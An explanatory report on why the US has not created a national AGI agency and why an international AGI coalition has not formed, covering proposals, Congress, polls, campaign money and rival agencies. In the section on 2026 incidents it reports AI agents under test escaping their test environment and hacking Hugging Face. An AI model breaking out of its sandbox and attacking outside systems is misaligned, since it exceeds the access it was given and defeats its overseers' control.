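# Obstacles to creating a national AGI agency and an international AGI coalition

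## What a national AGI agency and an international AGI coalition would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. A national AGI agency is a standing public body, with its own legal authority and budget, that builds AGI or directs its development in one country. An international AGI coalition is a group of states bound by agreement to build AGI or govern its development together. Researchers and government advisers have proposed both since 2023. Their usual models are the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, the Apollo moon programme, and CERN, the physics laboratory run by a group of mostly European states. As of December 2026, the US Congress has not created an AGI agency, and the best-known designs for a coalition have not been implemented.

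A frontier company is a private firm that trains the most capable AI models. In the United States, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of all five signed a voluntary accord on AI with President Trump in September 2026. Chinese firms follow closely with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says these models have "near-frontier performance" but attributes much of their apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

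### What counts as AGI

There is no agreed definition of AGI, and the choice of definition matters when a legislature has to specify an agency's purpose. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition and still be worse than humans at some of that work. The *2024 Report to Congress* from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, has a stricter definition, under which AGI matches or exceeds human ability in all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system as good as a competent professional in every field would meet the first condition but not the second, so officials running a programme under this definition could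 disagree for a long time about whether they had achieved AGI.

Drafters of laws often avoid the problem by counting computing power instead. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally treats a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure that a new secretary would adjust every year. Hausenloy and colleagues had suggested 10²⁴ in 2023. An inspector can check a computing threshold far more easily than a claim about human-level ability. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so a fixed threshold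 becomes outdated, and Hausenloy and colleagues accept that theirs would have to fall over time.

The White House has also made the terminology more confusing. Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the order also calls for a proposed federal definition of the new term. Until the term is defined, "Super Intelligence" in a federal document may mean any AI.

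### Builders, regulators and coordinators

People use "AGI agency" to mean three different kinds of body. A builder hires researchers or pays contractors, obtains computing power and trains the system. A regulator lets private companies build the system and licenses, tests or inspects their work. A coordinator brings together officials from existing agencies and tries to get them to act jointly.

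Most current proposals in Congress would create regulators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three, all of which would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is looser and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing office in the department, limit how fast a company's models may gain capabilities. A regulator with the power to set those limits comes close to directing AGI development, so it fits the definition of a national AGI agency even though it would never train a model. The Sanders and Casar bills go further. They would create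 a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and the House version would halt advanced development until the department was fully staffed and had its safety rules. None of these measures has become law.

A clear example of a coordinator is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four serving officials that Trump announced in October 2026 (CNN, *Trump announces leadership of AI task force*, 2026).

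Coalitions divide in much the same way, into joint builders, verifiers and forums. In a joint builder, states pool money and staff to develop AI together. A verifier checks that members keep to agreed limits, for instance on the size of training runs. A forum gives governments or their experts a place to talk and commits them to nothing more. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes three levels of verification. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In the second, an international body examines each country's rules, and sometimes their enforcement, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. In the most intrusive, inspectors visit large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder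 with each level.

### The legal instruments

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can issue one without a vote in Congress, but only under powers that the Constitution or existing law already grants, and a later president can revoke it. The order on "Super Intelligence" covers websites, reports and letters but does not change the wording of statutes, because only Congress can do that. The USCC commissioners urged Congress to write an existing order on technology supply chains into law so that challenges to its status would not hold officials back.

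A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that two-thirds of each house pass over his veto. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of 435 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They can't end debate in the Senate or override a veto on their own, so a statute creating an AGI agency will need Republican votes, and Trump's signature too unless enough Republicans join an override. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release, as The Standard notes. His administration's practice may differ, though. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration does now.

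An appropriation is a law in which Congress allows an agency to spend a stated sum, usually for one year. Congress votes separately on creating an agency and funding it, so it can create an agency and then underfund it. Annual funding is also a poor fit for a research programme that has to order chips and power supplies years ahead.

A treaty is an agreement that binds states under international law. In the United States, the president negotiates and signs it, and two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify it. If a treaty requires a ban on private conduct, such as large training runs, Congress will normally have to pass a statute as well. Presidents also make executive agreements without that Senate vote, but these cannot provide money that Congress has not appropriated.

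| Body | Legal act | Money | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| National builder | Statute | Research, chips and power at frontier scale, every year | Congress, the president, and in practice the companies that hold the technology |
| National regulator | Statute | Inspectors and testing | Congress and the president |
| National coordinator | Executive order or less | Staff time from existing agencies | The president |
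| Joint builder | Treaty, with statutes in member states | A share of frontier costs from each member | Every member's government and legislature, and holders of the technology |
| Verifier | Treaty, with statutes in member states | Inspectors and monitoring equipment | Every state that would admit inspectors |
| Forum | Joint statement | Meetings and a small staff | Heads of government |

The president can set up a coordinator in a day, and its members keep their existing salaries. A regulator needs a law and a budget, but the companies still pay for the chips. A builder must pay for the chips itself, and it also needs staff and models that frontier companies now have. A president could order an existing department to start a small building programme with funds Congress had already approved for similar work, but the programme would have no legal basis of its own and the next president could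 close it. A coalition faces the same difficulties in every member state, because each approves treaties and budgets by its own procedure.

This ranking holds only if the membership stays the same. A laboratory shared among allies may well be easier to found than an inspection regime between the United States and China, because allies can build together without opening their data centres to a rival. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult. By contrast, CERN is a working shared laboratory, and 35 nations are building the ITER fusion reactor together in France. However, these projects are weak evidence about AGI because neither gives its members a military lead.

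### What the main proposals ask for

Current ideas for international AI institutions come largely from two 2023 papers. Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, listed the jobs an international body might do and divided them among four institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on the risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, run jointly by governments and companies, would develop or buy advanced systems and spread access to them. An AI Safety Project, modeled on CERN, would give leading researchers the computing power and models they need for safety work.

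In the table's terms, the Commission is a forum of experts and the Governance Organization is a verifier. Neither the Collaborative nor the Safety Project is a full joint builder. The Collaborative might simply contract with existing developers, and the Safety Project would depend on those developers for access to models, which Ho and colleagues think they may be slow to grant. Ho and colleagues present all four as options with open questions, without advocating any.

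Hausenloy and colleagues proposed something far more radical, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A treaty would create it, and the signatories would forbid everyone else to train models above a set limit on computing power. Cloud providers would enforce the ban first, since they already track the size of their customers' training runs. Later, the members would trace advanced chips and withhold them from states that stayed out of MAGIC or broke its rules. Scientists at MAGIC would work in compartmentalized teams, on computers with no internet connection, and could go to prison for leaks. They would begin with models no stronger than those of 2023 and develop stronger ones only after proving these safe. All member states would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines, but far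 fewer would take part in the most advanced research.

MAGIC would thus be both a joint builder and a verifier, and it would need everything the table lists for each. Hausenloy and colleagues say that they do not address political feasibility, but they sketch a route in which the United States and a few other countries with most of the advanced development impose national bans, which then lead to a treaty. On that route, the international project cannot start until several governments have each overcome their domestic obstacles. Later designs include one from the research organisation Forethought and a European plan for a shared laboratory.

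In Washington the motive has mostly been to reach AGI before China. All twelve USCC commissioners approved the November 2024 report, which first recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to fund them, which would ease the problem of one-year appropriations. The secretary of defense would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that makes suppliers fill the most urgent defence orders first. The commissioners named no sum, as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* pointed out, and no agency to run the programme. Under this plan the state would mainly be a well-funded customer, and private firms would still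 do much of the building.

In *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy organisation, argued for several "moonshot" programmes in parallel. One would give the government a large AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, under a general, where construction could go faster and officials would have ready access. SCSP also proposed a six-month steering committee, modelled on the 1940 committee of scientists that helped launch radar and the atomic bomb, which the White House could appoint at once. Its proposal for a national infrastructure bank to lend to AGI projects would need Congress. SCSP also wanted options for attacking hostile AGI systems, and tighter export controls to keep the technology from rivals. Anyone building a national agency would have to settle who should own or control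 the technology at home before almost anything else. The memo has a single item on this, headed "The Nationalization Issue", in which SCSP calls on the government to clarify its own role and that of private companies.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) accept the case for a very large national effort but reject the Manhattan Project as its model. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that a secret, centralised military project would lose the public's trust, much as nuclear power suffered from its association with the bomb. It could also provoke a race to build data centres and power stations, which China builds faster. The USCC commissioners want the United States to have AGI first, whereas Chessen and Martell think the winner will be the country that applies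 AGI most widely. They compare AGI to a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon.

Chessen and Martell propose instead a public, civilian programme in the style of Apollo, with seven tasks: spreading AI skills and tools through the economy, applying AI in areas such as health care and teaching, researching neglected technical approaches, improving safety and security, building a national store of data, supplying more electricity, and using diplomacy to calm the rivalry with China. They estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 0.4% of US gross domestic product a year, which they put at $100 billion today. Most of the tasks would fit within an existing department, and each department answers to its own committees in Congress. Chessen and Martell do not say who would be in charge of the whole programme.

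## Political will: getting a government to decide

All of these proposals depend on a decision that the US government has not made. Commentators often blame a lack of political will, but the phrase is too vague to test. It is more useful to ask about four separate conditions:

- The issue is on the agenda, so officials with the power to act are spending time on it.
- A majority of legislators want the same measure, and not just some measure.
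- No veto player, meaning a person or body whose consent the change needs, is blocking it.
- Support outlasts the moment that produced it.

A government can meet one of these conditions and fail the others, and the evidence for each is different. Hearings and bills show what is on the agenda, and vote counts show whether a majority exists. Veto players usually state their positions in public. Only a change of president or a few rounds of budgets can show whether support lasts.

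### Focusing events and veto players

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely independently of one another. A new law becomes likely when someone joins all three during a short opening, which he called a policy window. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines focusing events, which can open such windows. These are sudden, uncommon events that do harm or warn of greater harm. Officials and the public learn about them at roughly the same time, so defenders of current policy have no chance to prepare before critics use the event against them. But an event alone is not enough. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more policy debate than hurricanes did, partly because scientists and engineers were already pressing for better earthquake preparation.

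In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis argues that a policy changes only if every veto player prefers the new policy to the existing one. Adding a veto player, or increasing the disagreement between two of them, usually leaves fewer policies that all would accept.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose government control of AI runs from 0 (none) to 10 (a complete ban), current policy is at 2, and each player prefers the policy closest to their own ideal. A House majority with an ideal of 7 would accept any increase. A senator with the deciding vote and an ideal of 4 would accept anything between 2 and 6. A president with an ideal of 1 would reject every increase, so policy stays at 2 however strongly the House feels. If a crisis moves the president's ideal to 3, he will accept anything up to 4, and Congress can pass a law, though a much weaker one than the House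 wanted.

### The argument that only a crisis will do

Many people who follow AI policy believe that only a crisis will produce an AGI agency. The argument has three premises:

1. An agency with its own powers and budget needs a statute.
2. In ordinary times, at least one veto player prefers the current arrangement to any such statute.
3. Only a crisis can change that player's mind or make blocking the statute too costly.

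If all three are true, there will be no agency without a crisis. Even a crisis might not produce one, because Congress might respond with a different law or the president might act alone.

The first premise is true of builders and regulators but not of coordinators, which a president can set up by himself. The second depends on particular people at a particular time, and Trump's position makes it plausible for now. The third is the weakest, because an election can replace a veto player without a crisis, and legislators can win his consent by giving him something else he wants. The National Science Foundation is a counterexample. Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime research, proposed a similar body in July 1945. President Truman vetoed a 1947 bill because it gave him too little control over the foundation, and he signed a revised one in May 1950. The Cold War helped, but no sudden event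 forced the decision. The process took almost five years, which would be a long delay for an AGI agency if developers are anywhere near their goal.

The argument also risks being true by definition. Something alarming happened shortly before most agencies were founded, so anyone who looks back for a crisis will usually find one. Birkland's definition helps because researchers can check its conditions without knowing what the government did next.

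### From Sputnik to NASA

The founding of NASA is the best-known case of a focusing event leading to a technical agency. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Americans could hear its radio signal, and the rocket that carried it suggested Soviet missiles could reach the United States. President Eisenhower told reporters the satellite did not add to his worries about national security. Pressure on him grew in November, when a second Sputnik carried a dog into orbit and Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings. In December a US Navy rocket exploded on the launch pad on live television.

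By then most of Washington wanted a larger space programme but had not agreed on who should run it. The Air Force and the Army each had its own rockets and plans. Some in Congress favoured the Atomic Energy Commission. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which took charge of military space projects. Another candidate was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian research body dating from 1915 that had about 8,000 employees and several laboratories.

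Eisenhower at first leaned towards the Defense Department. His science adviser, James Killian, and a committee of scientists argued for a civilian agency built on NACA. Eisenhower approved their plan in March and sent Congress a bill in April. Johnson wanted a powerful council to set space policy, which Eisenhower saw as a limit on his own authority. In July they agreed that the president would chair it. Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on July 29, 1958, less than ten months after Sputnik, and NASA opened on October 1.

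The armed services gave up some of their space work to NASA gradually. The Air Force lost human spaceflight in the summer of 1958, but the Army kept Wernher von Braun's rocket team until 1960. The Defense Department kept military space work, which made the losses easier to accept.

This history supports part of the crisis argument. Sputnik put space at the top of the agenda and moved a reluctant president to act. The law creating NASA passed even though Eisenhower was a Republican and Democrats controlled both houses of Congress. But Eisenhower sent the bill himself, so Congress didn't have to override a veto. NASA was also built around an existing agency, NACA, whereas private companies hold most of the staff and models that an AGI builder would need.

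The kind of event mattered too. A rival had done something the United States could not yet do, and the obvious response was to build. An accident with an American system would more naturally lead to demands for restraint. People who say that a crisis will produce an AGI agency rarely specify the kind of crisis, but if this pattern holds, a sudden Chinese lead in AI would help those who want an agency to build AGI, while a domestic accident would help those who want one to regulate it.

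### The incidents of 2026 and the White House Accord

The first major accident came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Neither company noticed at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models had gone beyond their test environments. Employees of AI companies called for restraint in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal in a September essay. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reported that OpenAI, that same month, cancelled the October release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

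The break-in fits Birkland's definition fairly well because it was sudden and unusual, and showed that greater harm was possible. But it directly damaged a technology company, and few voters would have noticed any effect on their own lives. Sputnik hurt nobody either, but it suggested to Americans that Soviet missiles could reach them.

The government's main response was the voluntary accord of September 29, formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Nvidia signed it along with the five main frontier companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

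- Controls inside the company monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they are meant to stop models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor makes its own assessment of the controls.
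- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It states no consequences for a company that fails to comply, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. It also reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

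On December 3, officials from Trump's AI task force met the companies and set dates. CNA (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance by then. An outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but judging the audit's quality is much harder, especially when the company chooses and pays the auditor.

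An earlier set of promises gives some idea of how long such support lasts. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments on testing and security from leading AI companies. After Trump won the 2024 election, reporters asked 16 signatories whether they would keep to them, and only some said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. That doesn't mean they broke their commitments, and the companies had made progress on several of them, but nobody could have made them continue. Trump also rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI soon after returning to office.

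A weak first response can still lead to an agency. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush created a coordinating office in the White House by executive order and resisted calls for a new department. He changed his mind in June 2002, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security that November. By that timetable, it is too soon to conclude that the Hugging Face break-in, which happened a few months ago, has failed as a focusing event. But the 2001 attacks killed almost 3,000 people, and a hacking incident is unlikely to put the same pressure on a president.

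### Trump's reasons and the new Congress

Trump opposes restraint mainly on the grounds that limits would let China overtake the United States and that AI investment supports the economy and the stock market. He also doubts the danger. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". A further incident might change his view of the danger but would not obviously weaken his argument about China.

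The Democrats who will lead both houses of Congress from January 2027 have promised to act on AI. A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, the next Senate majority leader, said that Democrats would make it a top priority (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). But at the press conference after his re-election as leader, Schumer described the party's legislation as a response to "costs, chaos, corruption" (Smith and Worcester, 2026, *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*).

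The AI bills that Democrats are preparing mostly concern electricity prices near data centres, independent testing of advanced models and companies' liability for harm. The plan closest to an agency in AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) is Abdul El-Sayed's. El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent body with power to police AI developers. In early December, AP found no consensus on which ideas would go into a final bill or whether federal rules should override state laws.

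Democrats also disagree about who in Congress should handle AI. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed bringing the discussion together in a select committee. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, said he would want to see the details first. Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense". Committee chairs have a reason to resist, since losing control of AI would also mean losing influence over a very wealthy industry. Cruz did say he hoped both parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

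His support could matter, because Democrats are four votes short of ending debate in the Senate. They would need 11 Republican senators, if everyone votes, and about 30 House Republicans to override a veto. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era of* (2026) reports that Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" and then "probably make deals". He offered deals again after Schumer's re-election.

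There are two ways around some of these obstacles, though neither avoids a veto. Schumer has said that Democrats may use reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so reconciliation could fund an agency but would be a poor way to give it licensing powers. Chris Van Hollen, who lost the leadership vote to Schumer by 38 to 12, had suggested considering a change to the Senate's rules to make laws easier to pass, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*.

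Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, suggested in AsiaOne's report that Democrats could add AI rules to bills Congress must pass every year. Trump would then have to accept the rules or reject a bill he needs. Mills also thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that a law is more likely than people expect. The must-pass route seems better suited to a testing requirement than to a new agency, which would give opponents many more provisions to fight over.

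### What the polls measure

Most Americans want the government to be more careful with AI. In an AP-NORC poll of September 24–28, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). UDN's *對AI疑慮升高？* (2026) reports on a larger Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on October 5 and surveyed 4,506 adults, 3,526 of them registered voters, with a margin of error of two points. In that poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation.

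Voters seem to have held this opinion before the incidents. In the October poll, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future, about the same share as in August 2025, almost a year before the Hugging Face break-in. A September 2025 Gallup poll, cited in Gold (2025), *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, found 80% in favour of keeping safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. The summer's events probably had more effect on what politicians and company leaders were willing to say than on what voters believed.

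Public opinion on competing with China on AI depends heavily on the question. Two polls made people choose between caution and staying ahead, and most chose caution. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% chose staying ahead. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, about eight in ten preferred a careful approach over developing AI rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. But when CBS and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on September 16–18, most wanted to slow AI down and also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Very few wanted to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). A politician could therefore cite good polling to support either a pause or a race.

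None of these polls covered an agency that would build AGI. The closest question is much older, from July 2023, when YouGov asked 1,001 voters about a federal agency to regulate AI. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 56% were in favour and 14% against. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which commissioned the poll, favours a cautious approach to AI. Voters agree on the need for caution far more than on who should enforce it. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI better than the other, a larger share than chose either party.

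It is also unclear how much AI affected the midterms. NPR describes a campaign dominated by the cost of living and public corruption. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor, but does not name the pollster. The polling question combined AI with data centres, which voters associate with noise and high electricity bills. A voter angry about a local data centre has no particular reason to want an AGI agency, and might well oppose one that needed more data centres.

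### Campaign money

Two groups funded largely by the AI industry and its investors spent heavily on the midterms. Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its backers include Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules, and Anthropic gave half of the $80 million its political committee had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

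Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and at least 41 won, while 10 of Public First's 17 won. These results are poor evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. The direct contests are better evidence. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent over $4 million on a Republican senator who lost a normally safe seat. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donations, and he withdrew a planned $25 million.

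Some lobbyists concluded that the industry's message had failed. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said that "beat China" had not resonated where it needed to. But the industry can block a new agency without winning the public argument, because any one veto player can stop a bill. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point after the election, saying that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

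The AI industry is also divided over regulation. Anthropic has paid for a campaign in favour of regulation, and some of its competitors' leaders have paid for one against it. Neither group campaigned for a public agency that would build AGI in competition with its donors. A proposal for such an agency would therefore start without an obvious source of campaign money, unless Congress wrote the law so that the agency mainly bought from frontier companies.

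### Why agreement to act does not produce an agency

Supporters of an AGI agency agree that the government must do something about AGI, but they want the agency for different and partly opposed reasons. The USCC commissioners want to reach AGI before China. Sanders wants to stop superintelligence, and a new group, Irreplaceable, has started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development. Others want public money for safety research, as in the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described.

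Suppose, as another invented example, that of 100 senators, 40 want an agency to win the race, 35 want one to slow it, and 25 want a laboratory for safety research. All 100 agree that the government should act. A bill to build AGI gets 40 votes, because the other two groups think it would make the danger worse. A bill to slow development gets 35, or 60 if every supporter of safety research joins, which is just enough to end debate but too few to override a veto.

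The research laboratory has the best chance of approval because its purpose offends the fewest people. Senators who want to slow development might accept it as a first step, and those who want to race might tolerate it if it cost little and left the companies alone. But it would likely also be the weakest agency, because it would neither build AGI nor control who does.

One answer is to combine the purposes and offer each group something. Chessen and Martell's seven tasks, for example, include both wider use of AI and better safety. A broad bill can win votes that no narrow one would get, and the Space Act similarly created a civilian agency while leaving military work to the Defense Department. But civilian and military space programmes could proceed side by side, whereas an agency ordered both to accelerate AGI and to slow it down would have to choose, and its supporters would keep fighting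 over the choice through every budget and appointment. That would threaten the fourth condition, lasting support, even after Congress had met the other three.

### The case against an agency

Some people oppose a national project because of the dangers of AGI. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) called the USCC's recommendation the start of a "suicide race". Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. He argues that a system better than people at general thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself very quickly. Nobody knows how to control such a system, and governments racing each other would have no time to find out. He would rather the United States built what he calls Tool AI to strengthen its industry, science and defence.

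A common reply is that companies are already racing, and that a single public project might reduce the number of developers who could make a fatal mistake. That works only if the government also stops or absorbs the private projects. Otherwise it would add one more competitor and probably provoke a stronger reaction from China. Tegmark's objection is therefore strong against a public project that competes with the companies, and much weaker against a regulator that could slow everyone down. The objection also depends on his claim that AGI would be uncontrollable, which he presents as the agreed view of leading experts, though they disagree about it. If researchers could learn to control such systems with enough time and money, a public project that did not have to race might be a good place to do it.

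Opponents also fear the concentration of power. A government with sole control of AGI could use it for surveillance, to win elections or to make itself impossible to remove, and the normal checks on an agency might fail if its systems were more capable than the people overseeing them. Supporters answer that a handful of executives already hold much of this power and are not answerable to voters. A statute could at least require reports to Congress, independent inspectors and court review, none of which the accord provides. These safeguards are worth having, but they depend on the executive branch obeying the law. Anyone who doubts that it would has good reason to prefer several private developers under a regulator to one developer under the president.

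The industry's main objection is that an agency would slow innovation. Investors seem to share the concern, since technology shares fell sharply two days after the midterms. AsiaOne attributes the fall partly to fears that the new Congress would slow AI development, though investors also worried that spending on AI would not pay off. A licensing agency could delay useful products, and large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than new ones. An agency that builds AI itself might hire away researchers and buy chips that private firms would have used.

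Defenders of regulation reply that accidents slow innovation too. OpenAI cancelled a major release in September, though no law required it to. This reply depends on whether an agency would prevent more disruption than it caused, and there is no direct evidence because no US agency has ever licensed frontier models. Voters are also less concerned than Trump that regulation would slow innovation. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of adults called it highly important for the government to promote innovation, far fewer than said the same about keeping AI under human control.

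## Dividing the work among existing agencies

Many government agencies already work on AI. The Commerce Department tests new models, the Energy Department runs the most powerful public supercomputers, and the Pentagon buys far more AI than any civilian agency. A new AGI agency would need some of their tasks, staff or money, or would compete with them for all three. Most political science research on how agencies react to new ones suggests that the existing agencies would resist.

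### Why agencies resist a newcomer

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Graham Allison argued that policy often results from bargaining among officials whose views of a problem depend on their department. For example, ten days passed between the decision to photograph western Cuba and the spy flight that found the Soviet missiles. Allison attributed part of the delay to a dispute over whether the CIA or the Air Force would fly the plane.

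James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency leaders care less about bigger budgets than about autonomy, meaning a clear mission and few rivals for it. They therefore fight organisations that try to do their work, and they are wary of joint projects. But they also turn work down. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for years, partly because drug cases would have exposed his agents to bribery.

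Not every agency would fight for every part of AI policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the government's testing center, works with companies that cooperate voluntarily. Having the power to license them would turn some of those companies into opponents, and by Wilson's reasoning NIST's managers might be glad to see that power go to another agency. The Pentagon would probably fight hard for control of military AI and care much less about who licenses chatbots.

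Amy Zegart's *Flawed by Design* (1999) examines how these fights shape a new agency. In January 1946 President Truman set up the Central Intelligence Group by directive to coordinate the government's intelligence work. It had no budget of its own and relied for staff on the State, War and Navy departments, each of which wanted to keep its own intelligence service. When Congress created the CIA in 1947, the law made the new agency responsible for coordinating those services but gave it little power over them. Zegart argues that Truman would not push for a stronger CIA because he needed the armed forces to accept a larger reform, which put them under a single secretary of defense. She concludes that weaknesses rivals build into an agency at the start are hard to remove later.

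Members of Congress also have a reason to defend existing agencies, because a committee gains influence from the agencies it oversees. The House Science Committee oversees almost all federal research, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, and Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to lead it from January, names AI among her priorities. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a select panel on AI, an idea that has also met resistance in the Senate. Members also claim work for their committees. Jim Himes, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that its chairman had kept it out of interviews with Nvidia's leaders, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Himes said the committee's regular briefings made it "uniquely positioned"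 to ask how restricted chips had reached China.

Together these ideas form an argument that an effective AGI agency is unlikely. It would need work, staff or money that other agencies have, and those agencies and their congressional committees will defend what they have. A president could overrule them, but may prefer to use the time and political favours for something else. Congress will therefore either create no agency or create one without the powers it needs. The CIA's history suggests that a weak agency deserves more attention as a possible outcome than it gets, because creating one lets everyone involved say that they acted.

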